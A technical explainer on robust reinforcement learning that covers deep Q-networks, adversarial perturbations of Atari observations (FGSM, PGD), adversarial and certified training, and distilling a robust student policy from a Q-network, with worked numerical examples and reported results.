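# Distilling a Robust Policy from a Value Network in Deep Q-Learning

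## Q-learning, attacks on observations, and distillation

Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to make a long series of decisions, such as the joystick moves in a video game. The network estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring, and the agent (the program that plays) takes the action with the highest estimate. The same network therefore both values actions and chooses them. An attacker who alters the input image by an amount no human would notice can often make the network choose a much worse action. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) proposed using separate networks for valuing and choosing actions, so that the one that chooses could be made robust to such attacks without changing how the other learns values.

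### Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent at each step is in a *state* s, takes an *action* a, receives a *reward* r and moves to a next state s′. In Atari 2600 games, a standard test bed, the state is roughly what is on the screen, the actions are joystick positions and button presses, and the reward is the change in score. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The goal is a policy with a high *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a *discount* factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, the value Fischer and colleagues used, a point 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today.

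The *Q-function* gives the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Its optimal version is $Q^*$. Anyone who had $Q^*$ could play perfectly by looking up the values and taking the action with the largest one. Nobody has it, but it obeys a consistency condition, the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \;\middle|\; s,a \right]$$

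In words, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Q-learning turns the equation into a learning rule by using the right-hand side as a target and moving the current estimate slightly towards it. The agent doesn't need a model of the game's rules because it observes r and s′ by playing. A table can store the values when there are few states, but Atari games have far too many possible screens for that.

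### The deep Q-network

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a convolutional neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN. Its input is the last four frames, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels. It has one output per action, so a single pass gives the values of all the actions. The 2013 version beat earlier learning methods on six of seven games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2015 successor that played 49. The architecture and training procedure carry over from game to game, but according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained on one game could not play another well.

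Training works on batches of past transitions (s, a, r, s′). For each one, the algorithm computes a target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

and adjusts the network's weights θ to shrink the squared difference between y and Q(s, a; θ). The weights θ⁻ are an older copy of θ. In ordinary supervised learning the correct answers exist before training starts. Here the target contains the network's own estimate of a later value, a practice called *bootstrapping*, so the answers move as the network learns and an error in one estimate can leak into the targets for others.

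DQN uses a *replay buffer* and a *target network* to keep this from going wrong. The replay buffer stores recent transitions (the last million frames in the 2013 work). Drawing training batches from it at random breaks up the correlation between consecutive frames, which are nearly identical, and lets the algorithm use each transition many times. The target network is the lagging copy θ⁻, which stays frozen between updates so that the target does not shift with every gradient step. Fischer and colleagues updated theirs every 2,000 frames.

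The agent also has to try things it does not yet rate highly. With some probability, the exploration rate, it takes a random action instead of the preferred one. Mnih and colleagues lowered this rate from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. (Papers write ε for the exploration rate and also for the size of an attack, which has nothing to do with it.)

As a result, the buffer contains many moves that the current network would not make. Q-learning can still learn from them because its target takes the maximum over next actions, regardless of what the player did next. This is called *off-policy* learning, and the two-network method relies heavily on it. Old weights and random moves can supply the data, so a different network can too, at least in principle.

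The last piece is the *dueling* design of Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In many states it hardly matters what the agent does. In the driving game Enduro, steering matters when there is a car just ahead and otherwise barely at all, but the network still needs to know how good the situation is. So Wang and colleagues split the upper layers into two streams. One outputs a single number V(s), the value of the state. The other outputs an *advantage* A(s, a) for each action, meaning how much better or worse it is than the state's value. The network then combines them:

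$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big)$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions. The subtraction of the mean looks fussy, but without it one could add 5 to V, take 5 off every advantage and get exactly the same Q-values, so training could not pin down either stream. It leaves the ranking of the actions untouched, which means that the advantage stream alone is enough to choose a move.

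Wang and colleagues also measured how close these decisions are. In the game Seaquest, after training, the average state value was about 15, while the average *action gap*, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, was roughly 0.04, or about a quarter of one percent of the state value. If the estimates for those two actions shift relative to each other by that much, the agent makes a different move.

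### Attacks on what the agent observes

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five parts of a reinforcement learning system that an attacker can target: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. An attack on observations doesn't change the game's true state, so it does harm only by changing the agent's choice of action. In Pong, for example, the emulator still computes the next frame from the ball's real position, but the network receives an altered image and sends the paddle to the wrong place.

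The usual limit on the attacker is that no input value may change by more than ε, the *perturbation radius*. For an input x, the allowed images form the set

$$\mathbb{B}_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

The cheapest way to find a harmful image in that set is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

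$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,a)\big)$$

Here a is the action the network originally preferred, and the loss L rises as the network's preference for a weakens. The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel the full distance ε in the direction that raises the loss, in one step.

According to Goodfellow and colleagues, such small changes affect the output because they add up across the inputs. For a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst perturbation shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. A DQN's input has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 values, so at ε = 1/255, the output of a linear unit that read all of them could shift by about 111 times the average size of its weights.

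Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the stronger, multi-step version. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathbb{B}_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t,a)\big)\Big)$$

with a step size α. The attack takes a step, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and steps again. The projection Π pulls any pixel that has strayed further than ε from its original value back to the limit. FGSM is the special case of one step with α = ε.

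An 8-bit pixel stores brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the networks typically receive it rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. A radius of ε = 1/255 lets the attacker make each pixel at most one level brighter or darker. Fischer and colleagues attacked with ε = 0.004, which is 1/255 rounded.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to try such attacks on trained policies at test time. They used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms, including DQN. DQN always takes the top-valued action, so the gradient of its choice is zero almost everywhere and the attacker can't use it. They therefore passed the Q-values through a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities, but only to compute the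 attack.

In many cases FGSM with ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more. This ε is about a quarter of one grey level, so saving the attacked frame as an ordinary 8-bit image would erase the change. An attacker using so small an ε must therefore alter the values after they are converted from pixels. That access is hard to get, so the result is better read as a measure of how brittle the policies are than as a practical threat. Policies trained with DQN were more vulnerable than the others, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Attacks computed on one network also worked, though less well, on another network trained for the same game, even with a different algorithm, so keeping the weights secret is not much of a defence.

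### Adversarial training, certification and distillation

*Adversarial training* means attacking the network during training and teaching it to give the right answer anyway. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as finding weights θ that minimise the expected value of $\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$, where y is the correct answer. The maximum represents the attack, which PGD approximates in practice. In an early version with FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit classifier's error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Classifiers trained on random noise of the same size still got 86% to 90% of attacked images wrong. *Contract And Conquer* (2026), a paper on attacking models whose internals are hidden, still rates adversarial training as the strongest empirical defence, meaning one supported by tests rather than proof.

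A network N has *certified robustness* at input x if one can prove that $\arg\max_a N(x')_a = \arg\max_a N(x)_a$ for every x′ in $\mathbb{B}_\varepsilon(x)$, so that no allowed change alters the decision. A network can survive PGD without being robust. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show an image of an eight that a network still read correctly after 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts, although an exhaustive search found an allowed change that made the network read it as a two. Their technique replaces each pixel with an interval and carries the intervals through the network. For example, if two inputs each equal 0.5 give or take 0.1, a unit with weights 2 and −1 must output 0.5 give or take 0.3. The network is certified at x if the lower bound on its preferred output is above the upper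 bounds on all the others. The intervals are often wider than the true range of outputs, so a failed proof does not mean that an attack exists. PGD, by contrast, can make a network look safer than it is. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that networks trained for certification generally do far worse on clean data than conventionally trained ones.

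*Distillation* trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs or decisions of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to compress large classifiers into small ones. A small digit classifier made 146 test errors when trained normally and 74 when it also learned to match the probabilities of a large network, which made 67. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, applied the idea to DQN by training students on recordings of a trained teacher's play. On Breakout, a student trained to copy the Q-values reached only 34% of its teacher's score, probably because the action gap is small and a student can match every value closely but still get the order of the top two wrong. A student trained to match sharply peaked probabilities computed from those values reached 95%. Distillation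 alone does not make a network robust. Defensive distillation was proposed as a way to do so, but later work broke it. Fischer and colleagues state that in their method distillation only creates a place to put a real defence.

### The method and the five test games

A Q-network learns action values from the replay buffer as usual. A student network with the same architecture learns to choose the actions to which the Q-network assigns the highest values. The robustness constraint, through either adversarial or certified training, applies only to the student. The student plays the game during and after training.

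Fischer and colleagues called this Robust Student-DQN, or RS-DQN, and tested it on Freeway, Bank Heist, Pong, Boxing and Road Runner. The scores of these games are on wildly different scales, as figures from Wang and colleagues show:

| Game | Random play | Human | DQN (2015 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.0 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| Bank Heist | 14.2 | 753.1 | 455.0 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 19.5 |
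| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 88.0 |
| Road Runner | 11.5 | 7,845.0 | 39,544.0 |

A loss of 20 points is about half the range of possible scores in Pong but very little in Road Runner, because the games are scored differently. Freeway counts successful road crossings, so the lowest score is zero. Pong is played to 21 and the score is the margin, so it ranges from −21 to 21. Boxing also uses the margin between the player's points and the opponent's. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation of the Atari environments, a long jab earns one point, a close punch two, and a knockout 100. In Bank Heist and Road Runner, points accumulate over successive levels.

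## Why robustness training can damage a Q-function

A DQN agent's play depends only on which action has the highest value. If you add 5 to every value in a state, or double them all, the agent makes the same move. Learning also depends on the values themselves, because bootstrapping uses them to compute the targets for earlier states. A constraint that keeps the same action ranked highest under attack can leave the agent's play intact but make the values wrong, and the network then learns from those wrong values.

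Fischer and colleagues used two networks to avoid this kind of damage. They wrote that adversarial training applied directly to the Q-network badly hurts its performance. They trained the student network with cross-entropy, a classification loss that falls as the student puts more probability on the teacher's highest-valued action, so the student has to match the teacher's decisions but not its Q-values.

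Seven years later, *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) gave the most detailed account of what goes wrong without the split. "Counterfactual" values are the values of actions the agent does not take.

### Two states and two actions

Korkmaz's first theorem rests on an example small enough to work through by hand. Two states, s₁ and s₂, lie at distance 1 from each other, and each offers two actions. The true value of the better action in s₁ is a tenth of the perturbation radius. With a radius of 0.05, the numbers are:

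| State and action | True value | Robust alternative |
|---|---|---|
| s₁, a₁ | 0.005 | 0.8 |
| s₁, a₂ | 0 | 0.7 |
| s₂, a₁ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| s₂, a₂ | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose the Q-function is linear in the state and matches the true values at both points. Between the points, each action's value must then follow a straight line. At distance ξ from s₁ in the direction of s₂, the values are

$$Q(\xi,a_1)=0.005+0.795\,\xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q(\xi,a_2)=\xi$$

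The lines cross where 0.005 = 0.205ξ, at a distance of about 0.024. An attacker who can move the observation by 0.05 can push it past the crossing and make the agent choose the wrong action, a₂, in s₁. Every linear Q-function that is right at both states has this weakness.

In the robust alternative, the value of a₁ is 0.8 all along the line and the value of a₂ is 0.7 + 0.3ξ. The two values cross a third of the way to s₂, far out of the attacker's reach. The agent still picks the correct action in both states, but the network's estimate of the best value in s₁ is 0.8, which is 160 times the true value of 0.005.

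The harm appears if we add a state s₀ just before s₁. In s₀ the agent can stop and collect 0.5, or go on to s₁ for no immediate reward. With γ = 0.99, the true value of going on is about 0.005, so the agent should stop. But bootstrapping from the inflated value of s₁ gives 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, so the agent goes on. The error changes the decision in s₀ even though it didn't change the one in s₁. Discounting shrinks such an error only slowly. Along a path of 100 unrewarded steps, the excess of 0.795 still adds about 0.29 to the value at the start.

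If a student uses the same four numbers as its action scores, it correctly picks a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂, and the attacker cannot change either choice. No training target contains the student's 0.8, so it can't spread to s₀. The Q-network keeps its 0.005 and passes the correct value back. The attacker can still easily change the Q-network's choice in s₁, but the student now chooses the moves.

The factor of 160 comes from the numbers Korkmaz picked and is much larger than robustness requires. If the values at s₂ are unchanged, raising a₁'s lead in s₁ from the true 0.005 to 0.0106 is enough to move the crossing beyond 0.05. Lowering a₂'s value to −0.0056 would produce that lead without any overestimation. The example does show that a linear function must get some value wrong to be robust here. A neural network could fit all four true values, keep a₁'s value highest for the first 0.05, and bend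 after that, though training may not find such a function.

### How a penalty can reorder the other actions

One common way to make a Q-network robust is to add a penalty to its loss. Korkmaz analyses this one:

$$R(\theta)=\sum_s \max_{\hat s\in\mathbb{B}_\varepsilon(s)}\Big[\max_{a\neq a^*(s)}Q_\theta(\hat s,a)-Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*(s))\Big]$$

Here a*(s) is the action the network prefers in the unaltered state s. For each state, the penalty uses the altered observation ŝ that maximises the Q-value of the best other action minus that of a*(s). The term is positive if the attacker can change the decision and negative if not. Training minimises the ordinary Q-learning loss plus R.

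The second theorem concerns a problem with two states and three actions, in which every action leads to the other state. Korkmaz states it in symbols, but it is easier to follow with numbers that meet its conditions. Suppose the true values of a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 1, 0.19 and 0.2 in s₁, and 0.19, 1 and 0.2 in s₂, so that a₃ is the second-best action in both states. Suppose also that the attacker can move the observation a straight-line distance of up to 0.1.

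At the true values, the penalty is about −0.659 per state. Raising the weights for a₁ and a₂ by 4% and lowering those for a₃ by 4% changes the values in s₁ to 1.04, 0.198 and 0.192. The penalty falls to about −0.695 per state, a total drop of 0.073 over both states. With γ = 0.99, the Q-learning loss rises from zero to only about 0.001. The distorted weights therefore have a lower total loss, even though they overstate the best value and rank a₃ last instead of second.

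Training lowers the Q-value of a₃ because it is the second highest in both states, so lowering it reduces the penalty without changing the best action in either. The network can't lower the Q-value of a₂ in the same way because the two states share one set of weights, and a₂ has to remain the best action in s₂.

Inflating the best action's value usually does more harm than swapping the second and third, because the bootstrapped target uses only the highest value in the next state and so passes the inflation on to the estimates for earlier states. The swap matters when the top action's estimated value later drops and the network selects the next action instead, or when someone uses the lower values for another purpose, such as training a student to copy all of them.

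Korkmaz proves both theorems for linear functions, and they are existence results: they show that such problems exist, not that they are common. The inflation, at least, does not depend on linearity. Take a game without randomness and a Q-function that satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, and multiply all the values by 1 + λ. The gap between target and estimate becomes

$$r+\gamma(1+\lambda)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-(1+\lambda)Q(s,a)=-\lambda r$$

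This error is zero on every step without a reward, so the Q-learning loss does little to prevent the change. The loss grows with λ², while a negative penalty falls in proportion to λ, so their total goes down when λ is small enough. A DQN can make this change just by scaling up its last layer.

Korkmaz's version of the penalty, however, omits a floor that the original included. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the penalty for its method, SA-DQN, and prevented each state's term from falling below −c, where c is a small positive constant. Once the preferred action leads by c under the worst attack, a bigger lead doesn't lower the penalty further. In the three-action example the lead is already 0.659, so with any c below that, the true values reach the floor and the distorted weights don't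 reduce the penalty. Distortion can still reduce it where leads are smaller than c, which may be common in Atari games, since the average action gap in Seaquest is about 0.04 even without an attack.

### Making Atari agents play their lower-ranked moves

To test whether real networks rank actions in the wrong order, Korkmaz made trained agents take actions they had ranked below their first choice. The standard agent was a double DQN, which reduces overestimation by picking the next action with one copy of the network and valuing it with the other. The robust agents were trained with SA-DQN, RADIAL and CAR-DQN, three methods that constrain the Q-network directly. CAR-DQN's inventors argue that robustness and optimality need not conflict.

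The test works as follows. In a randomly chosen fraction Ω of the states in a game, the agent must take its i-th ranked action. In all other states it plays its favourite. The loss is then

$$P_i(\Omega)=\frac{\text{score}_{\text{base}}-\text{score}_{\text{modified}}}{\text{score}_{\text{base}}-\text{score}_{\text{min}}}$$

where the base score comes from undisturbed play and the minimum is the lowest score the game allows. A value of 0 means that the agent lost nothing, and 1 means that it lost everything it could. Repeating this for values of Ω between 0 and 1 gives a *performance-drop curve*, and the area under the curve sums up how costly the substitution is.

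| Game | Agent | Area, second-best action | Area, worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | Standard | 0.191 | 0.398 |
| Bank Heist | Robust | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| Road Runner | Standard | 0.247 | 0.393 |
| Road Runner | Robust | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | Standard | 0.302 | 0.311 |
| Freeway | Robust | 0.351 | 0.241 |

If an agent ranks its actions correctly, replacing its best action with the second-best should lower the score least, and replacing it with the worst should lower the score most. The standard agent fits this pattern in Bank Heist and Road Runner, but in Freeway the difference between its two areas is too small, given their standard errors, to be reliable. The robust agent shows the reverse pattern in all three games. In Bank Heist, it lost much more by playing the action it ranked second than by playing the one it ranked last. The worst action can't lower the score less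 than the second-best does, so the network must have misjudged at least one of them in states that affect the score. In the usual form of Freeway, the player can only go up, go down or wait, so two actions remain once the best is excluded, and the robust network tends to rank the worse one higher.

The comparison between the two kinds of agent is weaker evidence than the reversal within a single agent, which is harder to reconcile with good values. The robust agent loses more from taking the second-best action (0.449 against 0.191), but its values could still be good, since it may spend more time in situations where only one move works.

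Korkmaz concludes that robust training assigns random values to the actions not taken. But if the values were random, the two substitutions would hurt performance about equally on average, and here substituting the lowest-ranked action consistently hurts it less. This looks more like the three-action example, in which the penalty pushes a decent second choice to the bottom of the ranking.

However, a Q-value describes taking an action once and playing well afterwards. Only the left end of the curve, where substitutions are rare, comes close to that. At Ω = 1 the agent never takes its top-ranked action, and the area under the curve combines results from all fractions. But Korkmaz also reports a comparison in which the robust agent's worst-action curve lies below its second-best curve at every fraction, so the reversal does not come only from the right end.

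In *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz ran part of the test on RADIAL. In Road Runner, taking the second-best action again reduced the RADIAL agent's performance far more than the standard agent's, and taking the worst action reduced it less.

The robust networks also assigned higher values to their preferred actions than the standard networks did, although the agents scored about the same. Similar play should bring similar returns, so the extra value is most likely overestimation. Earlier researchers had hypothesised that widening the action gap would reduce overestimation, but the robust networks had both wider action gaps and higher value estimates.

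The test goes back to a short 2021 paper, *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, in which Korkmaz compared SA-DQN with a standard double DQN over 10 episodes, substituting only the second-best action. The robust agent lost more. The standard agent's loss in Bank Heist never exceeded 0.55, even with substitutions in a large share of the states. Korkmaz suggested that training that emphasizes keeping the top action ranked first would neglect the accuracy of the values and could also inflate them, since Q-learning already tends to overestimate. The worst-action test, which provides the better evidence, first appeared in the 2026 paper.

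Disordered values may not matter much to someone who only wants a robust player, since the robust agents played about as well as the standard ones. They matter more for the two-network method, which uses the Q-network both to continue learning and to train the student. Korkmaz did not test a distilled student or its teacher. The teacher's loss contains no robustness penalty, so this particular cause of disorder is absent, but nobody has run the performance-drop test on such a network.

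### Early attempts to train on attacked frames

Fischer and colleagues could not have known these results in 2019. They cited two papers from 2017 for their claim that adversarial training hurts a Q-network, but neither paper supports it very well.

In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) trained DQN agents on Breakout and Pong until they played close to their best. They then continued training while attacking each frame with a fixed probability, using FGSM at a radius of 0.004. The score fell and then recovered at attack probabilities of 20% and 40%, but it did not recover within the experiment at 80% and 100%. Behzadan and Munir suggest that the replay buffer must first collect enough attacked frames for the random batches to represent them.

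The agents that recovered played almost as well on clean frames as agents that had never been attacked, and they played better than those agents when FGSM altered every frame. These results are fairly encouraging, though the paper shows the scores only in graphs. Zhang and colleagues report that the score on attacked Pong improved from −21 to −5, which is still a clear loss in a game that good agents win 21–0.

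Zhang and colleagues also ran the method again, attacking half of the training frames, and tested the result with a 10-step PGD attack at ε = 1/255. Their scores are much worse:

| Game | Clean, standard DQN | Clean, trained on attacks | Attacked, standard DQN | Attacked, trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 10.1 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bank Heist | 1,308.4 | 1,126.0 | 56.4 | 9.4 |

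In Road Runner, the agent trained on attacks scored 22,944 on clean frames and 14 under attack. The training lowered its score in normal play and gave it no protection. The stronger test probably explains much of the difference from Behzadan and Munir's 2017 results, because they used the one-step FGSM for both training and testing.

Bootstrapping is one possible explanation for the lower clean scores. When an attacked frame enters the replay buffer as the next state s′, the target for the previous step becomes r + γ max Q(s′ₐₜₜ, a′), where s′ₐₜₜ is the altered image. The network then learns the value of one state from an image designed to mislead it about the next. Behzadan and Munir give a similar description of the attack, in which the attacker alters s′ so that the target network identifies the wrong action as best. The agent also plays badly under attack, so the buffer fills with poorly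 played games.

The other paper, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017), is less relevant. Pattanaik and colleagues trained double DQNs on Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Mountain Car (driving an underpowered car up a hill), then trained them further under an attack that steered them towards bad actions. They tested the agents under changed physics, such as a different cart mass or pole length, rather than under altered observations. Returns were higher across a wide range of settings, so the adversarial training, if anything, helped the Q-networks. In Mountain Car the gains appeared mainly where the engine was only just strong enough for the climb. The returns are shown as colour maps, without figures for each setting, and the Q-learning experiments include no Atari games.

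Robustness training can also damage agents that don't rely on a Q-function. Zhang and colleagues tried it on PPO, an algorithm that learns a policy directly and uses a separate network only to estimate the value of each state. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the standard agent scored 3,168 when tested without an attack. An agent trained with half of its steps under attack scored 174, and one trained with all of its steps under attack scored 6. Keeping the policy separate from the value estimate therefore did not prevent the damage. It also matters where the attack enters the training. PPO learned from experience collected under attack, whereas RS-DQN uses the altered images in the student's loss but not in the Q-network's.

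## Training a student policy alongside the Q-network

Without its defences, RS-DQN is an algorithm that Fischer and colleagues call Student-DQN. It keeps three sets of weights: θ_Q for the Q-network, the lagging copy θ_Q⁻ that supplies the targets, and θ_S for the student. Each pass through the training loop has five steps:

1. The student sees the state s and picks an action a, with some randomness for exploration.
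2. The game returns a reward r and a next state s′, and the transition (s, a, r, s′) goes into the replay buffer.
3. At fixed intervals, the algorithm copies θ_Q into θ_Q⁻.
4. The algorithm draws a random batch from the buffer, and the Q-network takes one ordinary Q-learning step on it.
5. On the same batch, the student takes one step towards the actions that the newly updated Q-network ranks highest.

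A standard DQN has no fifth step and picks its own actions in the first.

The student uses only the state s from each stored transition. Its label for s is the action the current Q-network would select in that state, so the student doesn't learn to copy random or outdated actions from the buffer, even if it contains many.

Step 4 updates only θ_Q, with the target held constant, and step 5 updates only θ_S, with the Q-network's outputs held constant. An implementation has to enforce this separation. If the student's loss compares the two networks' values and its gradient also reaches θ_Q, training will pull the teacher's values towards the student's, and any distortion caused by a defence will affect the Q-function. With the gradients separated, the student can affect the Q-network only through the transitions it adds to the buffer.

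### One update in numbers

Take a state in Freeway with three actions: up, wait and down. The batch contains a transition in which the player went up and received no reward. The target network values the three actions in the next state at 1.40, 1.30 and 1.35. With γ = 0.99, the target for going up is

$$y = 0 + 0.99 \times 1.40 = 1.386$$

The Q-network's current estimate for going up is 1.20, so the squared error is 0.186², or about 0.035. Suppose the gradient step closes a tenth of the gap and leaves the other two values alone. (In a real network the actions share weights, so the others would move too.)

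| | Up | Wait | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-network before the step | 1.2000 | 1.2100 | 1.1000 |
| Q-network after the step | 1.2186 | 1.2100 | 1.1000 |
| Student's scores | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Student's probabilities (softmax) | 0.307 | 0.506 | 0.186 |

The teacher's preferred action is now up, so that is the student's label. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives to the label, −ln 0.307 = 1.18. Its gradient with respect to the student's scores is the probabilities minus the label, which is (−0.693, 0.506, 0.186). Gradient descent therefore raises the score for up and lowers the other two. If it could move the scores directly by one full gradient, which is much larger than a real step, the probability of up would rise to 0.572 and the loss would fall to 0.56.

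Before one small correction to one value, the label would have been "wait". Such flips are common in deep Q-learning. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changes the network's preferred action. For a double DQN on 15 Atari games, it changed in about 9% of states. In Pong the rate was still around 5% late in training, when the score had stopped improving. Hardly anyone expected changes to be this frequent. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000. The student is therefore learning from labels that keep changing, often for no good reason.

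### Squared error, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Cross-entropy is one of three obvious ways to train the student. Write Q and S for the two networks' outputs in state s, σ for the softmax, and a* for the teacher's preferred action. The losses are then

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \|Q - S\|_2^2 \qquad L_{\text{CE}} = -\ln \sigma(S)_{a^*} \qquad L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_a p_a \ln\frac{p_a}{\sigma(S)_a}, \quad p = \sigma(Q/\tau)$$

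Squared error preserves the most information from the teacher, since a student that minimises it reproduces every Q-value and could replace the teacher as a value estimator. But the loss has little to do with which action ranks highest. In the example above, a student that swaps the values of up and wait chooses the wrong action with a loss of only 0.00015, while a student that overstates all three values by 0.5 chooses the right action with a loss of 0.75, which is 5,000 times larger.

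With cross-entropy, near-ties disappear: the label is the same whether up leads by 0.0086 or by 10.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the student's probabilities with ones computed from the teacher's Q-values, and the *temperature* τ sets how sharply those favour the best action. For the values after the update, the student's targets are:

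| Temperature τ | Up | Wait | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.7% | 34.4% | 30.8% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 41.3% | 13.7% |
| 0.01 | 70.3% | 29.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.001 | 99.98% | 0.02% | 0.0% |

At τ = 1, the student learns almost nothing about which action to take. At τ = 0.001, the target is practically the same as the cross-entropy label, so the two losses are too. At values in between, the student learns that up is the best action, wait is nearly as good, and down is a mistake.

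Rusu and colleagues tried these four temperatures and settled on 0.01. Their finished teachers played with 5% random moves to vary the games. A buffer held the last ten hours of play, or 540,000 decisions, each with the teacher's values for all the actions. After every new hour the student took 10,000 training steps, and it saw 500 hours in all. For the final test, both networks started from positions that human experts had reached, so that neither could get by on a memorised sequence of moves. With students of the same size as their teachers, the scores as a percentage of the teacher's were:

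| Game | Squared error | Cross-entropy | KL, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33.9 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| Freeway | 99.4 | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Pong | 94.4 | 94.9 | 100.9 |
| Q*bert | 122.2 | 147.6 | 155.0 |

KL scores highest in all four games, though its lead over cross-entropy is large only in Breakout. Rusu and colleagues tuned the loss parameters on these same games, which slightly favours KL because only KL had a temperature to tune. They also trained a single network to play Freeway, Pong and Q*bert, which averaged 117% of the separate teachers' scores with KL and 105% with cross-entropy.

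Fischer and colleagues knew of this work and still found cross-entropy the most suitable loss for RS-DQN. They present this as a practical finding, but there are good reasons to expect it.

The best temperature τ depends on the scale of the Q-values, since doubling all the values has the same effect on the targets as halving τ. Rusu and colleagues distilled finished teachers, whose values had settled. When the teacher is still learning, its values can start near zero and grow by orders of magnitude, so a fixed τ would give nearly uniform targets early on and sharply peaked ones later. Cross-entropy depends only on how the Q-values rank the actions, so their scale doesn't affect it.

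KL also trains the student to copy the teacher's narrow margins, which works against robustness. A student that matched the 70/30 target perfectly would score "up" and "wait" only 0.86 apart, however long it trained. Cross-entropy keeps widening the preferred action's lead, which should make that lead harder for an attacker to overturn. Most defences from image classification also start from cross-entropy.

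Rusu and colleagues reasonably objected to cross-entropy because training only on an imperfect teacher's top choice could amplify the teacher's noise. Policy churn adds to this noise by flipping the top choice between updates, but a student that learns slowly enough to average over the flips ends up with soft targets anyway. For example, if the label in some state is "up" in 70% of updates and "wait" in the other 30%, the student's average cross-entropy is lowest when it gives the two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%. However, the student also loses the wide margin in those states.

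Squared error can still be a good distillation loss. *Improving Online Reinforcement Learning via Bidirectional Behavior Prior Distillation* (2026) reports that it worked better than KL for policies that output a single exact action, and worse for those that output a probability distribution. When the output is the action, such as a steering angle, a small squared error means a small mistake, which is not true of Q-values.

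### Students that outscore their teachers

The Q*bert student in the table beat its teacher by 55%, even though it was trained to imitate it. Rusu and colleagues found that much smaller students could also outscore their teachers. Over ten games, students with 25%, 7% and 4% of the teacher's parameters averaged 108%, 102% and 84% of the teachers' scores. Students did much worse in some games, such as Space Invaders, where these three sizes reached 79%, 49% and 21%.

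They suggest that a DQN needs a large network because it has to represent a series of different policies on the way to the final one, while the student has to represent only that final policy. They also see distillation as a form of regularisation that smooths away quirks the teacher picked up.

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers a more specific explanation. Early in training, bootstrapped targets can differ sharply between similar states. A network that fits them learns to treat neighbouring states separately, and continues to do so after the targets become smoother. A new student network trained on the finished Q-function never has to fit those early targets. In the paper's Atari experiments, adding random noise to the image changed the students' actions less often than their teachers'. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022)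 concludes from the same kind of experiment that copying the teacher's actions helped more than copying its values.

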